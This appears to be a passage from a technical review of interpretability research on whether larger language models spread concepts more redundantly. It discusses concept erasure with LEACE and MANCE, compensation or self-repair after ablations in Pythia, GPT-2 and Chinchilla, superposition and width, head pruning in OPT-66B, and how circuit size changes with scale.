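This is still weak evidence that larger models rely more on part of speech, because the erasure damaged other abilities too. A model that predicts each token only from its overall frequency would score 2.66 bits on the Pythia data. Three of the four Pythia models did worse than that after LEACE, which is hard to explain by the loss of part-of-speech information alone.

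Comparing SAL with LEACE confirms that the side effects are large. Both methods remove the same linearly readable information, but SAL raises LLaMA-7B's loss to 3.24 bits, compared with 1.73 for LEACE. The pattern across model sizes also depends on the method. With SAL, the loss is nearly flat across the LLaMA models, and Pythia-12B does worse than Pythia-6.9B, whereas with LEACE it does better.

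The random control matches the number of deleted dimensions but not how much the activations change. Activations probably vary much more along the directions that separate nouns from verbs than along random ones, so deleting the noun-verb directions is a bigger intervention regardless of what they encode. Larger models also usually have more layers and therefore undergo more erasures. In some models, LEACE made the activations grow out of control at certain layers, so Belrose and colleagues blended it with SAL wherever it increased the activations' overall variance.

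Even a clean version of this experiment would provide little evidence about redundancy, because it erases part of speech at every layer's input. A model that stores the concept in 20 layers would lose all its linearly readable copies, as would a model that stores it in two. The result therefore measures how much a model depends on the concept. Testing whether one deletion would be enough would require erasing part of speech at single layers in each of these models and comparing the damage with that from the full erasure.

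Erasure at every layer can also remove an ability almost completely. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained small transformers (three encoder and three decoder layers) from scratch to translate English sentences into Japanese or into logical formulas. They tested the models on sentences that put familiar phrases in unfamiliar grammatical positions. For one such pattern, they found a subnetwork that got about 91 percent of the sentences right in both tasks. Erasing information about phrase boundaries at every layer reduced its accuracy almost to zero in both. However, the score counts only fully correct outputs, so moderate damage to other abilities could also cause a large drop.

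### What linear erasure leaves behind

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured how much of a concept a nonlinear probe can still read after linear erasure, and tested whether a more flexible method could remove the rest. They used 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and three concepts: a person's gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They took activations from the layer halfway through each model, erased the concept and trained a small neural network to recover it. They scored the network by its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common class.

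After LEACE, the new probe beat that guess by 18.6 percentage points on average. The table shows the remainder for 11 of the models, in percentage points:

| Model | Gender | Safety | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.0 | 24.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.3 | 24.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.3 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.9 | 11.3 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 16.9 | 21.6 | 17.6 |
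| Gemma-3-4B | 16.5 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 16.1 | 17.6 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.0 | 32.7 | 34.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.2 | 31.5 | 36.9 |

The remainder does not change consistently with model size across families. For gender, it nearly doubles from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, but it falls from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B and is about the same in the smallest and largest Gemma-3 models. Model family seems to matter more than size. The remainders for gender and safety are about twice as large in Llama-3.2-3B as in Gemma-3-27B, which is roughly nine times the size.

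Some of the zeros may also be failures of the probe. After LEACE, the gender probe in Gemma-3-12B was exactly as accurate as guessing the majority class. When Avitan and colleagues then deleted two more directions, a new probe beat that baseline by 6.7 points. Deleting directions cannot add information, so the first probe must have missed some of the information about gender.

The two extra directions are the ones where the variances of the two classes differ most. Deleting them removes part of what LEACE leaves behind, since LEACE equalizes only the class averages. Across the 13 models, this brought accuracy for sycophancy almost down to that of always guessing the majority class, but left it 14.8 points above that level for gender and 11.5 for safety.

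MANCE (manifold-aware concept erasure) removes most of what is left by editing each activation separately. It trains a nonlinear probe and computes which small change to an activation would most affect the probe's prediction. It then finds the activation's nearest neighbors among the unedited activations and keeps only the part of the change that lies along directions in which those neighbors vary. This is meant to keep the edited activation within the range that natural text produces. The method takes 60 steps, each moving the activation by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbors, and trains a new probe every eight steps.

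Avitan and colleagues allowed each erasure to reduce accuracy on a related concept, such as profession when erasing gender. With a limit of 5 percentage points on that loss, the full method, which begins with LEACE and the two extra directions, brought the probe's accuracy to within half a point of guessing the majority class in 34 of the 38 cases that met the limit. These results only cover what a probe can recover from edited activations, because they did not feed the activations back into the models to see whether the models' answers changed.

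When edits could lower profession accuracy by at most 1 point, every edit that the full method made to remove gender from Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B exceeded that limit. Edits to the three Qwen2.5 models stayed within it, but the probe still predicted gender better than the majority guess, by 7.6 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 21.5 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 13.5 in Qwen2.5-3B. With a 5-point limit, the probe's lead over the majority guess fell to about zero in all five models.

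## How the rest of the network compensates for damage

After an ablation, later components sometimes restore part of the lost margin, which researchers call compensation or self-repair. If larger models compensated more strongly, concepts would be harder to remove from them even if those concepts were not spread more widely. But in the only task where researchers have compared model sizes after equal damage, larger models compensated less.

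### From a damaged head to the final answer

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied compensation using the sentence about Mary and John, where the right answer is "Mary". They tracked the margin between the two names through four stages.

Retrieval heads attend from the last position back to "Mary" and write a vector that raises its logit. Later, copy-suppression heads attend to the name the stream currently makes most likely and lower its logit. They also do this in the intact model, where the amount they subtract is called the standing suppression. The remaining heads and the MLP layers also add to the stream. Finally, the model normalizes the stream, dividing it by a number proportional to its length, and computes the logits.

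Suppose the intact margin is 4 and a researcher ablates retrieval heads that directly contribute 1 of it. If nothing else changed, the margin would drop to 3. But the suppression heads now find a weaker signal for "Mary", so they subtract only 0.2 instead of 0.5, which gives back 0.3. Other heads and MLP layers contribute 0.4 more than before. The stream is also shorter, so dividing by its length enlarges what remains and adds another 0.1. The margin ends at 3.8, a loss of 0.2:

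H = D − R − B − N = 1 − 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.2

D is the deficit, R is the suppression released, B is the net response of all the other components, N is the effect of normalization, and H is the harm that reaches the output. Gupta and colleagues define N as the change in the margin that the components' contributions don't explain, so the identity holds by construction. Any term can be negative, and a negative B, for example, means that the other components have made the damage worse.

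In GPT-2 XL, zeroing the ten strongest retrieval heads caused the rest of the network to compensate by 0.97 logits. Other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51 logits of this, and another 0.32 came from a reduction in suppression, which was 0.41 logits before the heads were zeroed. Normalization accounts for the remaining 0.14.

Only some of this compensation is redundancy. A head that starts writing "Mary" more strongly replaces the lost effect, but a suppression head only subtracts less, and normalization enlarges every logit regardless of what it encodes. All three keep the answer correct, so a researcher who looks only at the output cannot tell which one occurred.

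The suppression heads and backup heads also respond to different things. In the Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads but left it in place for every other component. The suppression heads weakened, as they would if they read the retrieved name directly. The backup heads hardly changed or contributed slightly less, although they had contributed more when the retrieval heads were fully ablated. The backup heads therefore seem to respond to wider changes in the computation, not just to the missing name.

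### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the logit of the model's top answer. They then applied resample ablation to that output and measured how far the logit fell.

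When a layer is removed, the logit of the model's preferred answer should fall by at least that layer's direct contribution, since later layers also lose an input they may need. "The Hydra Effect" found that for most layers it fell by less. In the paper's examples, removing one attention layer caused a later attention layer to contribute more, which the paper named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers often lower the logit of the preferred answer in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the attention layer was removed.

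Around the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Attention layers contributed more after ablations in early layers. After an ablation at layer 23, almost all the compensation came from MLP layers that had stopped lowering the answer's logit.

An earlier explanation for backup heads in GPT-2 small was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with spare parts. But dropout isn't necessary, because Chinchilla 7B was trained without it and still compensates for damage. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components anyway, so a model benefits from being able to work without them, but they did not test this.

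### How much normalization restores

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text rather than special tasks, in models from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B. They found compensation for many heads in the later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens, the compensation exceeded the head's lost contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction.

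They also showed that normalization can compensate on its own. In Pythia-160M, the attention heads in the last layer have no other component after them, so the new logit depends only on the loss and the rescaling:

new logit = (S / S′) × (old logit − direct contribution lost)

S and S′ are the numbers the model divides the stream by before and after the ablation. The same formula applies to a margin. If the margin is 4, the loss is 1 and the divisor shrinks so that S / S′ is 1.05, the new margin is 1.05 × 3 = 3.15 instead of 3. The factor multiplies the whole remaining margin, so even a small drop in the stream's length can offset a noticeable part of a small loss.

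The divisor usually shrinks after ablation, because the output of a head that contributes to the answer tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in Pythia-160M, using the 2 percent of tokens on which the head contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91 percent of these tokens after resample ablation, 99 percent after mean ablation and all of them after zero ablation.

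They estimate that normalization restores around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers and models. This estimate covers only the 2 percent of tokens on which each head contributes most, and they limited the restored share on each token to between 0 and 100 percent because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. They point out that the average could also be 30 percent if normalization restored more than the entire effect on 30 percent of tokens and little on the others.

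Rushing and Nanda traced part of the remaining compensation to a few neurons in the last MLP layer. Most of these neurons had been lowering the right answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. The neurons involved varied from text to text. In Pythia-160M, on the tokens where one head received the most compensation, no neuron was among the ten most helpful more than 16 percent of the time. Rushing and Nanda concluded that compensation probably has no single explanation.

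### Compensation as a standing opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that appear to compensate for an ablation were already counteracting the ablated component in the intact model. Ablation would remove what they were counteracting, so their opposition would shrink without any spare component having to switch on.

To test this, they varied the damage in steps. They built pairs of statements that differ in one detail, so that one is true and the other false, and asked four models for a verdict. The models were Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all in versions trained to follow instructions. For a neuron whose activation differs between the two statements, they describe any replacement value v by its dose:

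λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's two natural values, and Δ is its value on the partner statement minus its value on the current one. The value of λ is 1 when the neuron is undisturbed, 0 when it is set to the midpoint and no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it is given the partner's value.

Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. On the true statement, zero ablation is a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron well past its value for "false" (a dose of −1). On the false statement, it is a dose of 2, where 1 would leave the neuron unchanged, so it strengthens the signal it was meant to delete. Mean ablation does better on average, but its dose still varies between pairs. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for the two main name-writing heads of GPT-2 small and found that mean ablation fell outside the range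 from −1 to 1 on 8 percent of pairs for one head and 40 percent for the other.

In each of the four models, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that account for much of the verdict. Llama-3-8B has one core neuron among the roughly 459,000 in its MLP layers, and the other three models have two each. Replacing the core's value with its value from the partner statement reduced the verdict margin, summed over the true and the false statement, by 53 to 57 percent.

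This is a striking concentration for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the percentage overstates the core's share of the effect. Swapping every activation for the partner's would reverse the margin, a drop of 200 percent, so the core accounts for a little over a quarter of the possible change. The summed margin stayed positive in all four models. The models are also too similar in size to show a trend with scale.

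Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later component r contributes while the core is held at dose λ. They replaced r's activation with its value on the partner statement, under the matching dose, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. For doses from −1 to 1, they describe this contribution as a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the part of a component's contribution that does not depend on the core's signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to that signal. A component with a negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is called a relay. In Qwen2.5-7B, a neuron in the last layer has own = −1.79 and γ = −1.16. Its fitted contribution in the intact model is −1.79 − 1.16 = −2.95, so it works against the correct verdict. With the core at its midpoint, the contribution is −1.79. The neuron's opposition has weakened by 1.16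 logits, although it is only responding to a smaller input in its usual way.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The proportion depends on the selection, since Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output weights strongly favor or disfavor words for truth and falsity. The count of 68 also shows only that these components respond to the core, because the statistical test was for a nonzero slope and did not measure how well a line fitted.

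The evidence that the response follows a straight line comes from two doses, ½ and −½, that the researchers left out of the fitting. The lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance at these doses, depending on the model. But joining the nearest measured points predicted them with about a quarter of the lines' squared error, and a curve did even better. The response is therefore smooth on average but only roughly straight. Because the average covers hundreds of statement pairs, it could look smooth even if a component switched on abruptly in each pair, but at a different dose.

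They repeated the test on names in GPT-2 small, with the two main name-writing heads as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they examined responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. A copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, −0.89, about seven times that of the next head. An eighth head's response was curved but became linear once they also controlled the copy-suppression head, so it had apparently been responding through that head.

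### Where the accounts disagree

Ahmad and colleagues reject the idea that compensation is too noisy for a single rule to describe. However, they averaged over matched pairs on one task with one prompt format, while Rushing and Nanda examined individual tokens of ordinary text. A component could follow a simple rule on average and still vary unpredictably from token to token.

The disagreement over backup heads is harder to resolve. Gong and colleagues showed that a backup can in principle be entirely dormant in the intact model, and they also applied their search to eight models outside the GPT-2 family. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the backup in GPT-2 small to a coupling that was already active in the intact model. Five of the seven backup heads they tested fit that description. The other two showed no measurable response when the core changed, so they support neither account. A negative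 slope also doesn't prove that a head opposed the answer in the intact model, because a head that already helps a little and helps more as the core weakens has a negative slope too. Most researchers would call that head a backup.

The two estimates for normalization, 30 percent and at most 4.5 percent, are easier to reconcile. The lower one comes from Ahmad and colleagues' audit of three neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They replaced the core's activations with other naturally occurring ones or exaggerated versions of those, which does not necessarily shorten the stream. Deleting a component usually does, and they state that their audit does not apply to deletions.

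### Six Pythia models with equal damage

Whichever account is right, the hypothesis about size depends on how much of a loss the network compensates for. Gupta and colleagues measured this in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. All six nearly always ranked the right name higher, with average margins between 3.95 and 5.05.

Ablating the same number of heads in each model would damage some models much more than others, because the ten strongest retrieval heads contribute about 1.3 logits in one model and 3.7 in another. To compare the models fairly, Gupta and colleagues zeroed more and more retrieval heads in each one and estimated the outcome at the point where the deficit reached 0.5 logits.

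At that point, Pythia-410M restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. Pythia-12B restored only about 0.12 of the 0.5 logits it had lost, leaving a deficit of 0.38. Most of the recovery in Pythia-410M came from its suppression heads. Standing suppression was about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M, or 25 percent of its margin, compared with 0.2 logits and 5 percent in Pythia-12B. After the suppression heads responded, 27 percent of the deficit remained in Pythia-410M and nearly 90 percent in Pythia-12B.

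A second experiment separates the other responses. Gupta and colleagues used 1,000 prompts to choose which heads to weaken and by how much, aiming for a larger deficit of about 0.86 logits. They then applied the same interventions to 2,000 new prompts. The table gives the average results in logits, except for the last column, which gives the share of the deficit that did not reach the output.

| Model | Deficit | Released suppression | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalization | Harm | Share restored |
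|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

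The three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters recover the whole loss, while the three with 2.8 billion or more recover less than half. The restored share is the same at 6.9 and 12 billion, so it does not decline steadily with size. With only six models, it is hard to know whether size itself causes the drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion.

The small models also recover in different ways. Pythia-410M recovers mostly through released suppression. In the 1B and 1.4B models, released suppression contributes almost nothing, and other attention heads make up the loss. In Pythia-410M, these other heads restored about 80 percent of what remained after the suppression heads had responded. They restored all of it or more in the 1B and 1.4B models, and 9 percent in Pythia-12B. Normalization restored between 1 and 15 percent of the deficit, less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest.

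Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models may have more suppression to release after damage because suppression normally corrects an overshoot in the margin. In their measurements after every layer, the margin rose above its final value and then fell in the four smaller models, while in the two largest it was highest at the end. During training, the overshoot and the suppression broadly rose and fell together. But the 1B and 1.4B models also overshoot, and they released almost no suppression in the second experiment. The overshoot also disappears from the average curves if the right name is compared with all other tokens instead of just the wrong name.

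### Backup heads that still help

A small net response from the other heads could mean that few of them react, or that many react but their changes cancel out. To find out which, Gupta and colleagues identified the heads whose contributions had increased most and fixed their outputs at the values from the undamaged run.

In Pythia-12B, this increased the damage by about 0.30 logits, although the net response of the other heads had been only 0.07. The large model therefore still has heads that compensate for the damage. Changes elsewhere may offset much of their effect, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested that explanation.

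When the suppression heads were also held fixed, the harm in Pythia-12B rose to 1.02 logits, more than the original deficit of 0.85, so some of the remaining changes must have added to the harm. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, in which a later component works less well because it has lost an input it needs. B combines breakage with compensation, so a low value for a large model could mean either that its backup is weaker or that more of the network depends on the removed heads.

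One form of compensation can replace another, as in Pythia-1B. A single backup head supplied at least 90 percent of the model's positive response, yet holding that head fixed raised the harm by only 0.10. When Gupta and colleagues also held the two suppression heads fixed, the harm rose by a further 0.94, to about the full deficit. The suppression heads had apparently made up most of the loss when the backup head could not.

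### OPT models and compression

Gupta and colleagues repeated part of the comparison in OPT, a family of models from Meta, at four sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. With a deficit of 0.5 logits, the suppression heads offset less of the deficit in larger models, and in the largest model they slightly added to it. This supports the finding about suppression in a second model family, but it doesn't show how much harm reached the output, because other heads, MLP layers and normalization also contribute. In separate ablations without matched deficits, both the smallest and the largest OPT model compensated substantially.

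The comparison also matters to developers who compress models to make them cheaper to run, often by quantization, which stores weights with fewer possible values. Gupta and colleagues reduced the weights of retrieval heads to 4 bits, which damages the heads without switching them off. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55 percent in Pythia-410M to 91 percent in Pythia-12B, though not steadily, and from 41 percent in OPT-125M to 98 percent in OPT-6.7B. The deficits matched less closely than with ablation because two of the Pythia models never reached the intended deficit.

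The researchers also deleted half of all eligible attention heads. When the deleted half included many of the strongest retrieval heads, larger Pythia models compensated less than smaller ones. When the heads were chosen at random, compensation stayed near zero and showed no consistent trend with model size. Both kinds of compression left the suppression heads intact, which real compression might not do.

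### What weaker compensation means for removal

On this task, equal damage did more harm in the larger model, the opposite of what the difficulty claim predicts. Removing about 0.8 logits of direct contribution slightly raised Pythia-410M's margin but lowered Pythia-12B's by 0.58.

This doesn't settle whether the larger model spreads name retrieval more widely, because comparing the models at the same deficit deliberately leaves out how many heads a researcher must ablate to reach it. Gupta and colleagues identified 98 retrieval heads among the 384 attention heads in Pythia-410M, and 389 among the 1,440 in Pythia-12B. Most of the positive backup response came from 9 heads in the smaller model and 34 in the larger. In both models, then, about a quarter of all heads retrieve the name, and a little over 2 percent provide most of the backup. More heads take part in the larger model roughly because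 it has more heads, yet it restores less of the loss, so the number of participating heads is a poor guide to how well a behavior survives an ablation.

The result may not extend to concepts such as sentiment or truth. Retrieving "Mary" means copying a word already in the prompt. An abstract concept has no single word whose probability a suppression head could lower, so the mechanism that protected Pythia-410M might be missing. The experiment also used prompts from only 30 templates and one trained model at each size, and the reported error ranges cover differences between prompts, not between training runs.

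A model with several billion parameters can compensate strongly for damage. Chinchilla 7B restored about 70 percent of the lost logit on factual questions, while Pythia-6.9B restored 32 percent of its deficit on names. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from Chinchilla and tracked a single logit, but they are a reason not to assume that the Pythia result holds for all large models.

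## Whether single components matter less in larger models

Pythia-12B has almost four times as many attention heads as Pythia-410M, so each head would plausibly matter less in the larger model. A larger model also has more room for full copies of a concept.

However, a larger model may use its extra heads for things a smaller one cannot do, so a given concept may depend on as few heads as it does in the smaller model. Larger models are usually wider too, so concepts that share dimensions in a small model can have more distinct directions in a large one. That should make a single concept easier to isolate and delete.

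### Several concepts in one dimension

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is any property that the network represents, including concepts such as sentiment. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension.

Suppose a network stores two features, a and b, as the single number h = a − b. Both are usually zero and never negative. If a = 2 and b = 0, then h = 2, and a decoder that treats positive numbers as a and negative numbers as b gets both values right. If a = 2 and b = 3, then h = −1, and the decoder gets both wrong. Rare features are seldom both nonzero, so the decoder's error becomes negligible as they get rarer. A linear decoder does much worse and leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

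Deleting this one dimension removes concept a completely, but it also removes b, so superposition makes the deletion less selective without preserving a.

A concept can also be spread across several neurons without any superposition. Suppose two neurons encode concept A along (0.6, 0.8) and concept B along (−0.8, 0.6). These directions are perpendicular, yet both neurons respond to both concepts. Silencing the first neuron leaves 64 percent of A's signal along its original direction and 36 percent of B's. Projecting out A's direction instead removes all of A and none of B. If a wider layer spread A over a thousand neurons, silencing one would barely weaken it, but a single projection would still remove it.

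### What extra width does

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied the effect of width in a toy model, adapted from one that Anthropic researchers published in 2022. The model compresses a list of n feature values, x, into m numbers, where m is much smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wᵀx, y = ReLU(Wh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W is the direction of one feature, and the model uses it both to store the feature and to read it back.

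Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks the weights. With ordinary weight decay, the model stored only the most frequent features, and wider models stored more features. When they reversed the term so that it pushed each row of weights toward length one, the model stored all the features in overlapping directions, and wider models had less overlap.

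When a layer of width m holds many more features than dimensions, the cosine between two feature directions is typically about 1/√m if the model spaces them well. That is 0.036 at a width of 768 and 0.018 at a width of 3,072. Deleting one feature's direction reduces every other feature's squared length by the square of that cosine, or about 0.13 percent at the smaller width and 0.03 percent at the larger. If the number of active features stays the same, the deletion therefore disturbs other features less in the wider model.

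The toy model gives each feature exactly one row of W, so it cannot show whether extra width leads to copies. A model also does not have to be large to have room for copies. A space of width m can hold at most about m²/2 directions with equal overlaps this small. For a width of 768, that limit is about 295,000, several times the roughly 50,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary.

Liu and colleagues also examined four families of real language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, as in the toy model. The part of the prediction loss that depends on size fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's exponent of 1.

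This is good evidence that token directions overlap less in wider models. It is weaker evidence about concepts such as truth or sentiment, which the middle layers compute and which have no row of their own in the output matrix. The toy model has no attention heads or MLP layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these must also contribute to a real model's loss.

Two models with the same number of parameters can differ in how many features they must represent per neuron. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (2024) compares two such models, one twice as wide as the other. Since the parameter count grows with width² × layers, the wider model has a quarter as many layers and half as many neurons in total. If both models represent the same number of features, the wider one must represent twice as many per neuron. The note argues that superposition within a layer therefore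 cannot be a complete theory of how models represent features if scaling laws hold.

Depth may matter more among the largest models. According to Liu and colleagues, developers mostly increased width up to about 70 billion parameters but seem to have relied more on depth between 70 and 700 billion. Extra layers do little to reduce overlap within a layer, but they give the model more places to write a concept again after an ablation. So even if width makes concepts easier to isolate, that advantage might stop growing in the largest models.

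### Removing most of the heads in a large model

Michel, Levy and Neubig removed attention heads from models trained for translation and language understanding in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019). Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues removed heads from a much larger model, OPT-66B, which has 64 layers and 4,608 heads, in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022). They tested it on 14 tasks, including common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension, with up to five solved examples in the prompt.

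For each task, every head was scored by how sensitive the loss was to its output. The lowest-scoring heads were then zeroed, 10 percent at a time, without retraining the model. Average accuracy changed little until about 70 percent of the heads had been zeroed.

The MLP layers were less expendable. Without examples in the prompt, the model could lose about 20 percent of them before its average accuracy dropped, but only about 10 percent with examples. Removing 70 percent of the heads and 20 percent of the MLP layers together lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points without examples.

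Some single components still mattered a lot. On two tasks, removing one of the later MLP layers raised or lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. By contrast, removing any one MLP layer in the first 30 layers left accuracy on most tasks unchanged or slightly better, at least when the prompt contained at most one example.

Researchers have also removed whole layers. Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, cite two such studies from 2024. Gromov and colleagues found that models can perform nearly as well without many of their deeper layers. Men and colleagues measured how redundant each layer is.

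OPT-66B is only one model, so this result can't establish that large models in general contain mostly spare components. The same procedure might remove 70 percent of the heads from a small model too. Even after the cut, OPT-66B has almost 1,400 heads, nearly as many as Pythia-12B has in total. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model may be undertrained, in which case many of its heads might never have learned anything useful for these tasks. Removing such heads would do little harm because they contribute little, not because other heads duplicate them.

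### Why a stable benchmark score does not show redundancy

A model can seem robust to losing many heads even when removing a single head is enough to delete a concept. For example, a model might have 100 heads, only one of which carries grammatical number, and keep the same benchmark accuracy after a researcher removes the 70 heads that matter least for that benchmark. If the benchmark depends on grammatical number, the head that carries it ranks as important and stays in the model. If the benchmark doesn't depend on it, that head may be among the 70 removed, and the model loses the concept with no change in accuracy.

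Something similar may have happened in OPT-66B. Bansal and colleagues scored each head on copying, using repeated sequences of random tokens. As they removed heads, the total score of those remaining fell quickly and steadily, even while average accuracy on the 14 tasks held up. This shows that heads can be unimportant for the benchmarks and still have a measurable ability to copy, though the total does not directly test copying by the whole model.

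Which heads can be removed with little effect also depends on the task. Bansal and colleagues removed heads from OPT-66B, starting with those least important for ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, and tested the model on two common-sense tasks, COPA and Winogrande. Accuracy hardly changed until half the heads were gone. With 70 percent removed, it fell sharply when the prompt contained no examples. When heads were instead ranked by their importance for the task being tested, removing 70 percent reduced accuracy only a little on average.

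Accuracy could also stay stable during pruning if some heads were real backups of others. Removing a dormant backup does not affect the loss while the main head still works, so pruning would remove the backup early and leave the main head in place. Accuracy would then be the same as if the backup had never done anything. Finding a backup requires ablating the main heads first, as Gong and colleagues do in their search.

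### A clearer intermediate concept in a larger Gemma model

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) examines one concept rather than a benchmark average. Its experiments use prompts such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the right continuation is "Ottawa". A model can answer by first inferring that Oshawa is in Canada, which the prompt never states, and then recalling Canada's capital.

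The researchers looked for attention heads that carry the country by copying activations between two kinds of question. For example, one prompt asks for the calling code of a university's country and the other asks for the capital of a city's country. If a head carries only the country, patching its output from the calling-code prompt into the capital prompt should make the model answer with the capital of the university's country, not its calling code.

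In Gemma-2-27B, two heads in the same layer had a strong effect of this kind. Patching them put the other country's capital among the model's ten most likely answers at least 73 percent of the time, and made it the top answer more than 40 percent of the time. Before patching, that capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

The same experiment on Gemma-2-2B also identified a few heads, but their effect was weaker and their outputs separated the countries less cleanly. *Latent Concept Disentanglement* conjectures that larger models may have more specialized components. If so, a single component could matter more in a larger model, contrary to the claim that larger models spread concepts widely.

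A serious weakness of the comparison is that the smaller model is much worse at the task. With 20 examples in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B found the capital from a city 72 percent of the time and the calling code from a university 58 percent of the time. When it gets a university's calling code wrong, it may not have worked out the country, so there may be no clear country to copy. Comparing only questions that both models answer correctly would remove much of this problem. The researchers also ran only one type of patching experiment on the smaller model, compared with at least ten on the larger one.

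Patching shows that the two heads can supply the country, but it doesn't show that the model depends on them, since other heads may carry it too. A second pair in a later layer also had a strong effect in several experiments, and doubling the patched signal sometimes worked better than copying it unchanged. This could mean that other components still carried the original country, although the experiments did not test that. Deleting both pairs would show how much the model depends on them. The one or two core neurons behind true-or-false verdicts also indicate that strong concentration is at least possible in models of several billion parameters.

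### Circuits in Pythia models of different sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared how Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters perform four simple tasks. The tasks were the one with Mary and John, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, choosing a year later than one in the prompt, and making a verb agree with its subject.

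For each task, researchers searched for a circuit, a small set of connections that preserves at least 80 percent of the model's performance when all other connections carry activations from a misleading prompt. They then counted the attention heads and MLP layers in the circuit. Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for years, 0.72 for names and for verbs, and 0.6 for pronouns.

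These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests. They cover only six Pythia model sizes, so a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and only the one for years does. Tigges and colleagues also averaged each model's circuit size over checkpoints throughout training, although they note that circuits from early checkpoints, when the model performs poorly, are generally not meaningful.

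The smallest model, Pythia-70M, adds another problem because it never learns the name task. A similar problem arises in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which compares five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. On its task, the four larger models were at least 92.9 percent accurate, while Pythia-70M reached 30 to 67 percent and differed from the others on several measures of its circuits. An apparent effect of size may therefore be due to the smallest model's failure at the task.

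Even if circuits reliably grew with model size, each concept might not use a larger share of the model, because larger models also have more attention heads. The heads that retrieve a name make up about the same share of Pythia-410M as of Pythia-12B. Circuit size also excludes spare copies, because a search for the smallest sufficient set of components discards them.

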